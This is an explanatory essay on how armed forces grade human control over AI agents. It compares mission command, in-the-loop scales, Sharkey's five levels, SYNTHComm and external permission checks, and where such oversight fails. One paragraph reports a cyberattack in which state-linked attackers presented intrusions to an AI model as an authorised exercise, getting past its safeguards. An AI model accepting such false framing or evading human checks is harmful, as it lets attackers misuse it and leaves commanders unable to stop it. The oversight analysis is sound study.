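# Levels of Human Control over AI Subordinates in Military Command

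## What command and control mean, and how levels of control are drawn

Levels of human control specify how much of a decision a person keeps when another person or a machine does part of the work. Armed forces have long set such levels for soldiers, and engineers have defined them for machines since the 1970s. Armed forces are now beginning to give tasks to AI agents, so both practices apply. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out its own steps towards it. It may control an uncrewed truck or aircraft, or it may be software alone, such as a program that plans and orders a brigade's fuel deliveries. Some people call an agent an AI subordinate if it receives missions from a human commander and decides how to carry them out, while others hold that a machine cannot be anyone's subordinate.

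How an AI subordinate should relate to its commander depends on what command involves. Command and control are different things, although soldiers usually combine them in the phrase "command and control", or C2.

### Command and control

The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines command as the authority a commander lawfully holds over subordinates through rank or assignment. It divides command into responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. A commander may delegate authority to a subordinate, who then decides in the commander's name within some area, but the commander remains accountable for the outcome. After a 2017 raid in Yemen that left an American serviceman dead and caused civilian casualties, the head of US Central Command testified publicly that he was responsible for what his forces did and failed to do in the region.

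Control is a narrower authority than command. It applies to part of what subordinate organisations do and covers the carrying out of orders. The commander gives direction, reports come back, the staff compares them with the plan, and the commander corrects the plan or the force. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, read the Australian text as saying that command includes leadership tasks while control concerns execution. In short, command is the authority and responsibility to decide what a force will do and why, and control is directing and checking how its members do it.

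A commander can therefore loosen control without giving up command. The Australian Defence Force gives the example of submarines, which normally receive direction and send reports only at long intervals, whereas troops landing under fire need constant communication. The submarine's captain and the officer on the beach are equally under command but subject to different amounts of control, and a level of control is one such amount.

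Under the Australian definition, no machine could be a commander, because command depends on "actions only human beings can perform", whatever technology may bring. It is less clear whether a human can command a machine in the full sense. An officer can assign a machine to a task, but the machine holds no rank. The doctrine describes command as directing how human beings behave towards each other, so it was written with people in mind as both commanders and subordinates.

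### Prescriptive command and mission command

Commanders have two ways of coping with the uncertainty of war, and the Australian Defence Force places them at opposite ends of a spectrum. In prescriptive command, the commander tries to reduce uncertainty by collecting information, writing detailed plans and requiring strict compliance with them. Subordinates send reports up the chain of command and receive orders in return. This method is slow, and it fails when events move faster than the orders or the enemy cuts communications. In mission command, the commander accepts uncertainty, states the mission, its purpose and its limits, and lets subordinates decide how to act. Until 2024, Australian doctrine taught mission command as a single concept. The current edition places it at one end of the spectrum, with a declared bias towards it.

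Commanders mix the two styles. In mid-1918 Lieutenant General John Monash planned an attack on the French village of Hamel that combined tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft, which was new at the time. He wanted the tanks to lead. His subordinates preferred an infantry attack behind a rolling artillery barrage, with tanks in support, and he adopted their plan because he thought either could work. He then took closer control, visiting battalion commanders three levels below him to make sure each knew his role, and once the fighting began he allowed no departure from the plan. The corps took its objectives in 93 minutes. Hamel shows a commander changing the level of control between planning and executing the same operation, though one success under one gifted general proves little about which style is better.

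Some operations call for close control throughout. The Australian Defence Force's examples are offensive cyber operations, short-notice humanitarian work in an unfamiliar culture, and operations amid strategic rivalry, where a miscalculation could be calamitous. Even under mission command, an inexperienced team gets more detailed orders than an experienced one, and a team with low trust gets closer control. The level of control over human subordinates therefore already varies with their competence, the trust they have earned, and the stakes.

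The term "mission command" translates the German *Auftragstaktik*. According to the Australian Defence Force, the Prussian Army developed the approach after studying Napoleon's successes, especially Austerlitz in 1805 and Jena in 1806, where he defeated the Prussians themselves. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an essay on AI and military leadership, emphasises technology instead, arguing that nineteenth-century armies fought over such distances and at such speeds that no general could direct a battle from the centre. The two accounts are broadly compatible, but if poor communications made mission command necessary, better ones might make it superfluous. Some writers in the 1990s already expected digital networks to end it.

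Mission command has more mixed origins in the United States. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) trace it through Civil War reformers who combined Prussian methods with American tactics, and through generals who studied after 1945 how outnumbered German forces had fought on the Eastern Front. The latest revival began in 2012, after central control had failed to keep pace with events in Iraq and Afghanistan.

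Definitions of mission command differ on how much authority the commander delegates. NATO's version combines centralised intent with decentralised execution. Some officers shorten this to "centralised planning and decentralised execution", but the essay on AI and decision-making objects that the shortened formula is nearly empty, because even the Russian army, with its rigid and detailed orders, leaves execution to the lower ranks. Mission command differs in that the subordinate also decides. The same applies to machines, so one that only executes a plan, however skilfully, is not working under mission command.

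### The principles behind mission command

Western forces agree less on the principles of mission command than talk of a common philosophy suggests. Hepworth and colleagues compared the principles published by NATO and the forces of Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Canada. Of the six most common principles, mutual trust, shared understanding and commander's intent each appear in five of the six lists. The other three, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance, appear only in the Australian, American and Canadian lists.

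Mutual trust means that the commander relies on the subordinate's competence and good faith, and the subordinate relies on the commander for support after an honest mistake. Shared understanding means that both understand the problem, the surroundings, the purpose and the risks in the same way. It takes work to produce, and subordinates must be able to speak up when they have not understood or when they doubt the plan.

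Commander's intent states a mission's purpose, method and desired end state. The Australian Defence Force wants it no longer than a few brief paragraphs, so that subordinates can remember it and act on it when the plan no longer fits. The "method" outlines what the force as a whole must accomplish, without telling each unit how to do it. Mission orders also assign results, resources and limits, and let the recipients decide how to achieve the results.

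Disciplined initiative means that subordinates make their own decisions within the commander's intent. Australian doctrine makes it a duty. Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then act for the purpose behind it. If time allows, they call the commander first and propose a course of action. If they cannot make contact, or an opportunity is about to vanish, they act within the intent and report as soon as they can. Before acting on their own, they weigh whether the gain is worth the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. Neglecting an opportunity deserves harsher censure than an honest error of judgement. Disciplined initiative also depends on risk acceptance by the commander, because subordinates who are punished for every mistake will soon wait for orders.

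The American list, as Jensen and Kwon give it, adds competence to these six, and the Australian list adds both competence and verification. Verification means that the commander keeps checking, at carefully chosen moments and on carefully chosen points. Mission command is often misread as "set and forget", which the Australian Defence Force calls a fundamental error. Subordinates help by giving a back-brief, in which they restate the mission and their plan so that the commander can correct any misunderstanding. Without it, the doctrine writers warn, the commander will imagine a different battle from the one the subordinate is fighting. There is disagreement about which of these principles a machine could satisfy.

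### Weapons control orders

Air defence has the most explicit grades of freedom for human subordinates, because a missile crew may have very little time to act and may shoot down one of its own side's aircraft. American forces use three standard orders:

- **Weapons hold:** the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order from the proper authority.
- **Weapons tight:** the crew may fire only at targets that it has identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
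- **Weapons free:** the crew may fire at anything that it has not positively identified as friendly.

Units may fire on an unidentified aircraft under "free", within the rules of engagement, but not under "tight". Commanders can set different orders for different weapons, areas and times. They can also let lower levels set them. U.S. Air Force doctrine, for example, lets an air defence commander delegate weapons control status to the tactical level, under conditions and limits that reflect the threat and the complexity of the engagements.

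A separate setting determines whose permission a shot requires. Under centralised control, the crew must ask a higher headquarters before each engagement. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and steps in only by exception, for example to protect a friendly aircraft. A crew that has lost all communications operates autonomously, and its commander takes full responsibility for firing, within the rules of engagement and the last orders received. The choice between these modes depends partly on the target. Permission to engage a ballistic missile commonly rests with the missile unit itself, since there is no time to ask. Permission to engage enemy aircraft normally stays at a higher level, because the risk of killing a friendly pilot matters more than a few seconds' delay.

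### A scale for machines

Engineers faced the same problem in undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms for tasks such as searching for and recovering objects. Divers were near the limit of the depths they could safely reach, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do the job alone. The practical answer was to have a computer run the arm for short stretches while a person monitored it, stepped in or gave it new instructions. Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible divisions of labour between person and computer in ten levels. The table condenses the restatement in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which became the standard version.

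| Level | What the computer does | What the human keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The choice among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The choice among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The freedom to take it or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Approval |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the human objects | A veto |
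| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Knowledge after the event |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The right to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Whatever the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Nothing |

The biggest difference is between levels 5 and 6. If a distracted or overloaded operator does nothing, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The lower levels also differ more than they seem to. A person who picks from three options makes the final choice, but the computer has already discarded all the others.

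Military writers mostly use three cruder terms. Pilling (2015), in *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, a report for Australia's defence science organisation, explains them using the cycle of sensing, thinking and acting that a machine repeats. A human *in the loop* must approve each significant action, usually a decision to target or fire. A human *on the loop* watches and can stop the machine but need not approve its actions. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine acts on its decisions without oversight. On the longer scale, level 5 is the clearest case of a human in the loop and level 6 is the clearest case of a human on the loop, while levels 8 to 10 leave the human out of the loop. Level 7 falls between on and out of the loop because the machine reports an action too late for the human to stop it, but perhaps in time to stop the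 next.

The air-defence modes correspond closely to this shorthand. Headquarters is in the loop when a crew is under centralised control, on the loop when control is decentralised, and out of the loop when the crew has lost contact. The comparison is limited because a crew that loses contact still has trained people at the launcher, using their own judgement under orders and law, while a machine operates alone once the last human is out of its loop.

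A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In an air-defence battery, for example, the radar may scan the sky without help while a computer sorts the tracks into friendly, hostile and unknown. The crew decides whether to fire, and the missile then guides itself. Automation is high for gathering, analysis and action but low for the decision, so no single level describes the whole battery. The computer also influences the decision, because the crew relies on its labels. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A crew that once searched the sky now checks what the machine reports, which is a different skill.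 Some critics doubt that any scale of levels is a sound guide.

### What separates an AI agent from a pre-programmed weapon

Many weapons already act with nobody in the loop, and most of them are not agents. Pilling classifies machines by how well their designers can foresee the conditions a machine will meet and what it will do. An automatic system, such as a simple traffic light, turns a few inputs into fixed outputs. An autopilot is an example of what he calls an automation. Such a system handles far more data, but its designers know beforehand what the inputs mean, and it commonly shuts down or hands control back when conditions leave the expected range. An autonomous system works in surroundings that its designers could not fully foresee. It pursues a goal through several steps, often has to plan ahead, and may arrive at solutions that nobody expected.

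On this account, a land mine is near the automatic end of the scale. It explodes without human approval but makes no choices. Torpedoes and cruise missiles that set their own final course are only semi-autonomous, as are weapons that home in on a preset type of radar signal. Such a weapon may have what Pilling calls firing autonomy, the ability to open fire without human approval, but people have already decided what counts as a target. Target selection autonomy gives the machine much more freedom, letting it pick targets from a broad description according to their value.

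An AI agent is an autonomous system. A pre-programmed weapon follows a path or rule set in advance, whereas an agent told to keep a bridge under observation until dawn has to work out where to go, when to move and what to do if fog closes in. Engineers can in principle test an automated system input by input, or even prove it correct. Pilling points out that neither method is enough for an autonomous system, because nobody can list all its inputs. Its commander cannot know beforehand exactly what it will do, and at least in that respect it resembles a human subordinate.

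Whether a machine is an agent and whether a human is in its loop are separate matters. A mine acts without a human in the loop but is not an agent, and a machine can be an agent even if it must ask before every move. The distinction matters on missions that last for hours, because each of the ten levels describes a single decision, while an agent makes a long series of them, from choosing a route to choosing a target. A commander who approves every decision gains little from having an agent, but one who approves none may learn too late what it has done. A commander can instead set a delegation limit, which is a stated bound, such as a distance, a length of time or a class of target, beyond which the agent must report or ask. The order "weapons tight" limits a human crew in much the same way.

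Writers fall into three camps on where to set such limits and what kind of relation they create between officer and machine. One holds that humans should keep more of the decision as the possible harm grows, with the closest control over the use of lethal force. Another, which includes Hepworth and colleagues, wants commanders to treat a capable agent much as they treat a good subordinate, by telling it their intent and its limits and leaving the execution to it. The third regards AI as equipment, not a subordinate of any kind, and holds that the people who build, field and use it are accountable for its effects.

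## The case for closer human control as the stakes rise

People who want closer control as the stakes rise argue that the level of control should depend on how much harm an action could do. They hold that a human must be able to judge any consequential action before an AI agent takes it, and to stop it. In their view, an agent needs closer control when it chooses a house to attack than when it chooses a road, even if it is equally reliable at both, because attacking the wrong house may kill a family, while taking the wrong road wastes fuel.

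Supporters of this view outside the armed forces include the heads of the UN and the Red Cross, who renewed their call for international limits on autonomous weapons in August 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*. Others have given orders to fire, such as Ramos (2026), who draws on his own mistake to argue for closer control in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, the platoon of US Army Rangers he led was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, when radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. He authorised his men to engage, and they fired on the wrong position, wounding two Rangers.

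Ramos thinks that software that combines sensor feeds and flags contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He still wants a person to make the decision, because a machine matches sensor data to statistical patterns, whereas a soldier has to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. His story is poor evidence that people shoot more accurately than machines, since he had good information and experienced men and still got it wrong. It is better evidence of clear responsibility, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision was his, and nobody had to reconstruct afterwards who had made it.

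### Meaningful human control

Diplomats, campaigners and engineers usually call this demand "meaningful human control". Definitions vary, but four elements recur: an operator with enough training and information to understand the system, enough time and means to direct or stop it, predictable and tested behaviour, and a framework of accountability.

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018) wants whoever starts an attack to be fully aware of the target area at that moment, to notice any change since the planning, and to take an active mental part in the attack. He also wants that person to have time to consider what the target is, whether the attack is necessary and whom else it may hurt, and to have a quick way to suspend or abort it.

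Predictability matters because operators cannot really direct a system if they cannot foresee what their instructions will lead to. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) argue that control is meaningful only if the machine behaves predictably enough in its operating environment and the humans have enough mental capacity left to control it. Predictability is the hardest element for an AI agent to satisfy, given the limits of testing. Van Diggelen and colleagues also think people can answer for a decision only if they had control over it. Brennan Deveraux (2026) addresses similar issues in a monograph for the US Army War College, which sets out a framework for using autonomous weapons based on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

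Each element is of little use without the others. An abort switch does not help an operator who learns of an attack two seconds before impact. An operator with plenty of time and a perfect view still lacks control over a machine that responds to the same instruction differently each day.

People who accept all four elements can still disagree about what the human should control. Roff and Moyes (2021) ask whether the phrase refers to the technology itself or to the wider situation in which someone uses it. Article 36, the disarmament group that Moyes leads, has called for control "over individual attacks", which requires human involvement in each one. If the phrase covers a whole operation, a commander might need to exercise control only once, before launch. *Command Responsibility* (2021) argues that such ambiguity helps diplomats agree but has little value in a legal obligation. The Pentagon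 avoids the phrase and instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

Van Diggelen and colleagues add that meaningful human control is a matter of degree, because it can vary with the setting and with the people and machines available. Its supporters have therefore tried to divide it into levels.

### Sharkey's five levels for weapons

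Sharkey wrote his guidelines for government experts meeting at the UN in 2018, when he chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners. He condensed research on how people supervise machines, which also produced the ten-level scale, into five levels of human control over attacks.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
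| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 on psychological grounds, even though approval before each attack is what "a human in the loop" usually means and many people would regard it as a sufficient safeguard. People reason quickly and automatically before they reason slowly and deliberately. In fast reasoning, they settle ambiguous evidence without hesitation, invent intentions to fit a story, favour whatever has just been suggested to them, and overlook missing evidence. Farm workers loading rakes onto a truck can look like fighters loading rifles,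 and a man firing a gun may be shooting at a wolf that is after his goats.

An operator who receives a single target from a computer is therefore inclined to accept it without deliberating, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators working at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. In an August 2026 newspaper column, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher on human authority over autonomous systems, similarly warned that oversight is shrinking to accepting or rejecting a confidence score.

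Level 4 adds time pressure and, like level 6 on the ten-level scale, lets the action go ahead unless a human objects. Sharkey argues that this undermines the presumptions that protect civilians under the law of war. His example is the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. He rejects level 5 because the program makes both critical choices, which target to attack and whether to use violent force.

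Sharkey accepts level 2 only if the operator has the time and attention to judge each candidate, including whether any of them is a lawful target. Ranked lists especially worry him, since a hurried operator will tend to choose the top one. Time and attention seem to matter more than the level. An officer with ten seconds to pick from a list fails most of Sharkey's requirements, while one with an hour, an independent view of the area and a single proposed target might meet all of them. Sharkey could reply that a single suggestion biases even an unhurried officer, but a list also creates bias through what it omits.

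Level 5 is no longer hypothetical. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers whom AI had identified as targets. It also reports that similar machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) is more cautious about the report of the Ukrainian test, and contrasts it with American practice, in which AI may find and rank targets but a human decides whether to engage. Sharkey would accept that practice only if the human chooses among targets and has time to think.

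Because all five levels concern attacks, they do not by themselves link the level of control to the level of risk. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) link the two with "if-then" rules. Each rule describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will perform its tasks, then names the level of control that the law would require for that use. Amoroso and Tamburrini keep Sharkey's levels with small changes. For example, they mention no time limit for the supervisor to override the program at level 4. Such rules could allow level 4 for a ship defending itself against missiles far out at sea but require level 1 for any attack in a town.

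### Annett and Giordano's levels for military AI

Most of a military agent's tasks do not involve firing weapons. Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, drew up levels of human control that cover analysis, planning and movement as well as weapons. The table condenses the version in *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026).

| Level | What the system does | Human role | Main risk | Required engagement |
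|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive AI | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | Makes the decision directly | Too much confidence in the output | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory AI | Ranks options, makes predictions and shapes plans | Holds the main authority but relies on the AI | Fewer options and early bias | Question the model's assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory autonomy | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set bounds | Oversees and can intervene | Passive watching, as machine-driven action comes to seem normal | Planned points for intervention and compulsory reviews |
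| 4. Conditional autonomy | Selects and acts independently within defined missions | Exercises authority beforehand, through design and authorisation | Responsibility spreads among many people | Build in ethical limits and lines of accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action | Unclear attribution, escalation and loss of clear command | Institutional control, testing before use and limits in doctrine |

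Annett and Giordano do not rule out any level, but they attach a different duty to each, and that duty moves from the operator to the institution as the system gains freedom. They ask for "meaningful human involvement", by which they mean a lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what the system produces, either at the point of decision or through authority over its design. A level 4 system could fire without anyone looking at the particular target and still meet that definition, but Sharkey's conditions would exclude it.

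The difference comes from their claim that human judgment moves, rather than disappears, as autonomy increases. At level 1, an analyst weighs the evidence and decides. At level 2, the analyst still decides, but the AI has already framed the choice by ranking the options. By level 4, people have made their judgments long before the event, when engineers wrote limits into the software and a commander authorised a set of missions. Those judgments still affect what the machine does, but they cover kinds of cases, and nobody deliberates about the particular case when it arises. In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano also describe authority spreading across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a result. They conclude that the danger comes from weak human engagement and that autonomy does not raise the risk by itself.

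Van Diggelen and colleagues agree that a person can control a machine in advance, but only if that person correctly foresees the morally important features of the situation. In their example, an operator sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the village is as the operator imagined it, the human made the moral decision and the drone carried it out. But if the drone comes upon a funeral procession the operator did not foresee, the human may have lost control, because no one has decided what the drone should do. The Israeli Harpy, a weapon that circles in search of a particular kind of radar and attacks it, can fly for at most two hours, which limits this problem because its user has to predict only a short period. Human judgment made in advance therefore covers only what someone foresaw, which may not be much when an agent is on a long mission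 in a crowded place.

Annett and Giordano's remedy is Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), a model of command in which humans and AI share the work at every level of autonomy. An early version, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), sorts tasks by function. Systems that gather intelligence or classify sensor data get more freedom, but a human must immediately evaluate and approve any decision to designate or engage a target. Designers write the basic logic, commanders set the mission and its ethical boundaries, and supervisors in the field keep live contact so that they can override or halt the system. Any fault must produce a signal that a person will notice in time to act before the fault has consequences. The system also keeps a permanent record of its decisions and of what its operators told it.

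Annett and Giordano accept that human approval may cause some delay in exchange for better discernment, and argue that only humans can currently weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. The 2026 version adds compulsory human checkpoints at stated thresholds of escalation and lets commanders adjust the level of autonomy to the mission. High-risk situations get more human involvement, and urgent ones can get more autonomy with safeguards. But a situation can be both high-risk and urgent, as when a rocket launcher is parked beside a school and may be about to drive away. Annett and Giordano give no rule for deciding whether the risk or the urgency should prevail. Some proposals, including a later form of SYNTHComm in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, would score control on a continuous scale instead of dividing it into levels.

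### Oktenli's check outside the agent

A level of control is only an intention unless something enforces it. Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in June 2026, criticises American policy for requiring human judgment without a mechanism that guarantees it. He begins with a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers linked to a state presented the operation to an AI model as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations. Its own safeguards did not stop it because the false description made the operation appear to be allowed.

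Oktenli therefore wants to check permission outside the agent. The agent proposes an action, and a separate mechanism at the point of action checks whether the commander's authority covers it. Engineers can strengthen the check by anchoring it in hardware the agent does not control. An enemy who deceives the agent can then make it propose a strike, but cannot make the mechanism release the weapon by deceiving the agent. Units could use the same arrangement for agents they did not build and cannot inspect, since the check limits what an agent may do and does not depend on knowing how it reasons.

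Before a grave action, the mechanism makes the agent wait a limited time for a human to authorise it, and the agent aborts if no one does. Inaction is the default, which reverses Sharkey's level 4. The authority an action needs depends on how critical its target is, so the same action may need approval in one place but not in another. The agent must also turn to a human if its inputs become less trustworthy or if its proposed action does not match its own assessment. Every request ends with the agent acting, handing the matter to a human, holding or aborting.

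The default protects against a supervisor who is absent or overloaded, but it offers less protection against one who approves too quickly. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites work by Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on action bias, the human tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. A supervisor with limited time to decide on a proposed strike may show both this bias and automation bias. Sharkey would class the arrangement as level 3 and reject it unless the pause were long enough for real deliberation.

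Inaction also carries risks. Holding fire is usually the safer error when an agent is deciding whether to attack a truck, but it can be fatal when the agent is defending a ship from an incoming missile. Oktenli's argument is strongest for irreversible attacks, which are the cases he stresses. He sets out a requirement for future systems but reports no trial of such a system.

### One surveillance agent and four requests

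Suppose an AI agent flies an uncrewed aircraft over a road junction near a village. The aircraft carries a camera, a radio jammer and one small missile. During the night the agent makes four requests: to move two kilometres for a better view, to film a farmhouse and record radio signals around it, to jam a transmitter that seems to be guiding enemy drones, and to strike a truck parked beside the farmhouse. The table applies the three schemes to these requests.

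| Request | Sharkey | Annett and Giordano | Oktenli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Outside the scale | Probably level 3, with planned points for intervention | The agent acts alone |
| Collect | Outside the scale | More freedom, at level 3 or 4 | The agent acts alone |
| Jam | Outside the scale unless it counts as an attack | Human checkpoint if it crosses an escalation threshold | Depends on what the jamming would affect |
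| Strike | Level 1, or level 2 with time to deliberate | Immediate human evaluation and approval | Hold, then abort unless a human authorises it |

Oktenli gives moving and collecting as examples of low, reversible stakes, and Annett and Giordano want more latitude for intelligence work. But collecting can become more serious. If the agent labels the truck an enemy vehicle and marks it for attack, it has designated a target, which Annett and Giordano reserve for human approval. Filming a farmhouse may also intrude on the people who live there, and van Diggelen and colleagues count even small reconnaissance drones as morally sensitive for that reason.

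Jamming is the hardest request to classify, and none of the three schemes mentions it. It destroys nothing, and its direct effect ends when the agent switches the jammer off, but it can still cause irreversible harm. For example, an ambulance crew may be using the same frequency, and a patient could die because the crew could not call ahead. Under Oktenli's rule, the agent might jam an isolated drone link without asking but would have to ask near a hospital. The rule works only if someone knows who else is using the frequency.

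Annett and Giordano, like Oktenli, would let an officer approve the agent's proposal for the strike. Sharkey would want the officer to study the area and decide whether to attack at all, or at least to choose among several possible targets without hurry, rather than just say yes to a picture of the truck. The stakes depend on place and circumstance as well as on the type of action. Oktenli's example of a strike that needs approval is one near protected civilian infrastructure, which may leave room for less supervision elsewhere. The Cipher Brief explicitly allows for this, describing commanders who assign authority by risk, from searching for the enemy in a defined area to finding and destroying targets there in a major war with no civilians present.

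### Harmless steps that add up

All three schemes, like the ten-level scale, grade one decision at a time. Oktenli recognises that this is a problem, because an agent may make hundreds of small decisions a minute, and the sequence may be harmful even when each decision is permissible.

Suppose the surveillance aircraft is working near a hostile border. It moves closer for a better view, switches on its radar and jams an enemy radar that has begun to track it. A commander might have approved each step in advance as minor and reversible, but together they could look like the start of an attack to an air-defence crew across the border. A software agent at headquarters can cause similar trouble. Acting within its permissions, it may delay one fuel convoy, reduce another's load and lend a reserve tanker to a neighbouring unit, leaving a battalion without enough fuel to move at dawn.

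Oktenli's three design features do not fully solve this. Checking permission outside the agent addresses the danger of deception, and the pause addresses the shortage of time. But tying authority to the target's criticality still judges each action by what it affects, so a sequence of actions would pass if no single step affected anything critical.

In Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano argue that human approval of the final strike comes too late. By the time the officer sees the truck beside the farmhouse, the agent has already chosen where to fly, what to film and which vehicle to report. The officer can refuse the strike but cannot easily know what the camera missed. They reject approval of every earlier step as too slow, and would instead build the commander's intent into the software beforehand.

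A commander can also set delegation limits on totals and combinations. The agent might have to report after an hour of independent work, after its second use of the jammer, or before it both jams and approaches a border on the same flight. Such limits catch sequences that somebody anticipated but are less help with others, some of which the compulsory reviews in Annett and Giordano's level 3 may catch.

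### Setting the stakes in advance

If control is to follow risk, someone has to specify the risk before the agent acts. Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026) shows how that might work. Carey starts from the premise that the war in Ukraine has made it impossible to rely on human approval of each strike, because jamming cuts the link and the fighting moves too fast. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 voiced a similar worry about speed, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Carey still holds that control should follow risk, but he has humans make their decisions in advance, on a map, instead of approving each strike.

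Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells and give each one a risk class, a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. Every autonomous system would carry a certified rating for what it can reliably do. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with a high enough rating could attack a defined class of target without asking for approval. In a cell containing a hospital, only a system with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need direct human control. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could switch modes when it crossed a boundary, even if it had lost contact. When a cell's time expired, the drone would drop to its most restrictive mode. If something went wrong, investigators could ask who classified the cell, when, and on what information.

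Carey concedes that the hard part is making these designations accurate and keeping them accurate as the battle moves. A family fleeing the fighting may enter a cell an hour after a staff officer has marked it as empty, and a drone without a link will go on treating it as empty until the designation expires. Shorter time limits reduce that danger, but they also ground or restrict the drone sooner, since it cannot receive a new designation while the enemy is jamming it.

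The enemy can interfere with the assessment of risk too. Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), warns that an opponent may corrupt a drone swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks while the swarm's records remain consistent. The same method could weaken his own check on permission. A mechanism outside the agent can block a strike on a hospital only if its data identify the building as a hospital. If those data come from the agent's sensors, an enemy who corrupts the agent's picture may corrupt the mechanism's as well. An independent source, such as a list of protected sites loaded before launch, would help identify buildings but not people on the move.

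Allies may disagree about what counts as a high stake. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines three NATO members operating one network of sensors and weapons. One requires a human to authorise every engagement, another permits autonomous attacks inside an approved area, and a third treats the same action as routine self-defence. He proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form, and that the shared system apply the most restrictive one and record which it used. The allies would also rehearse their disagreements in exercises. This would settle the question before launch, but the most cautious member would set the pace for everyone. The proposal also assumes that the allies' thresholds can be ranked from loose to strict. If one ally is strict about places and another about types of target, the system would have to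 apply both restrictions at once.

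## The case for commanding AI by intent, as a subordinate

An agent that must ask before every serious step can work only as fast as people answer, and it stops when nobody can answer. Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical that armed forces would acquire autonomous systems and then control them so closely that their autonomy is wasted. Armies avoid this waste with human subordinates through mission command, which Hepworth and colleagues want to extend to machines.

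Under the proposal, called meaningful human command, a human commander sets the intent, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine decides how to carry out the mission within them. The machine may also divide the mission and assign parts of it to other machines. Most of the human's work comes before the mission, in training with the machine, certifying what it can do and expressing the intent in a form it can process. The motto is "human command, AI-supported control". Robots would even hold the equivalent of a rank, showing which missions a robot is fit for, where it stands in the flow of information and how much initiative it may take. Holding a rank would not mean that robots are treated as people.

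Hepworth and colleagues present meaningful human control as a form of micromanagement, although their own definition of it does not require the operator to steer the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, so they could accept many missions in which a commander sets limits and then leaves the machine alone. Their actual disagreement is about whether someone must be able to intervene while the machine is acting, which Hepworth and colleagues think nobody can guarantee in war.

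### Harm, a thinking enemy and speed

They give three reasons why military robots differ from civilian ones: armed forces intend to do harm, face an enemy who thinks, and try to decide faster than that enemy.

Because the machine is used with intent to harm, users need strong assurance about how it will behave, and someone must be accountable for it. Hepworth and colleagues add that supervising the machine closely puts more stress on soldiers in battle. This is their weakest reason for loosening control. If supervision is stressful, a commander could instead give each supervisor fewer machines. Sharkey also starts from the fact that the machine may kill, but concludes that a human should deliberate about each target.

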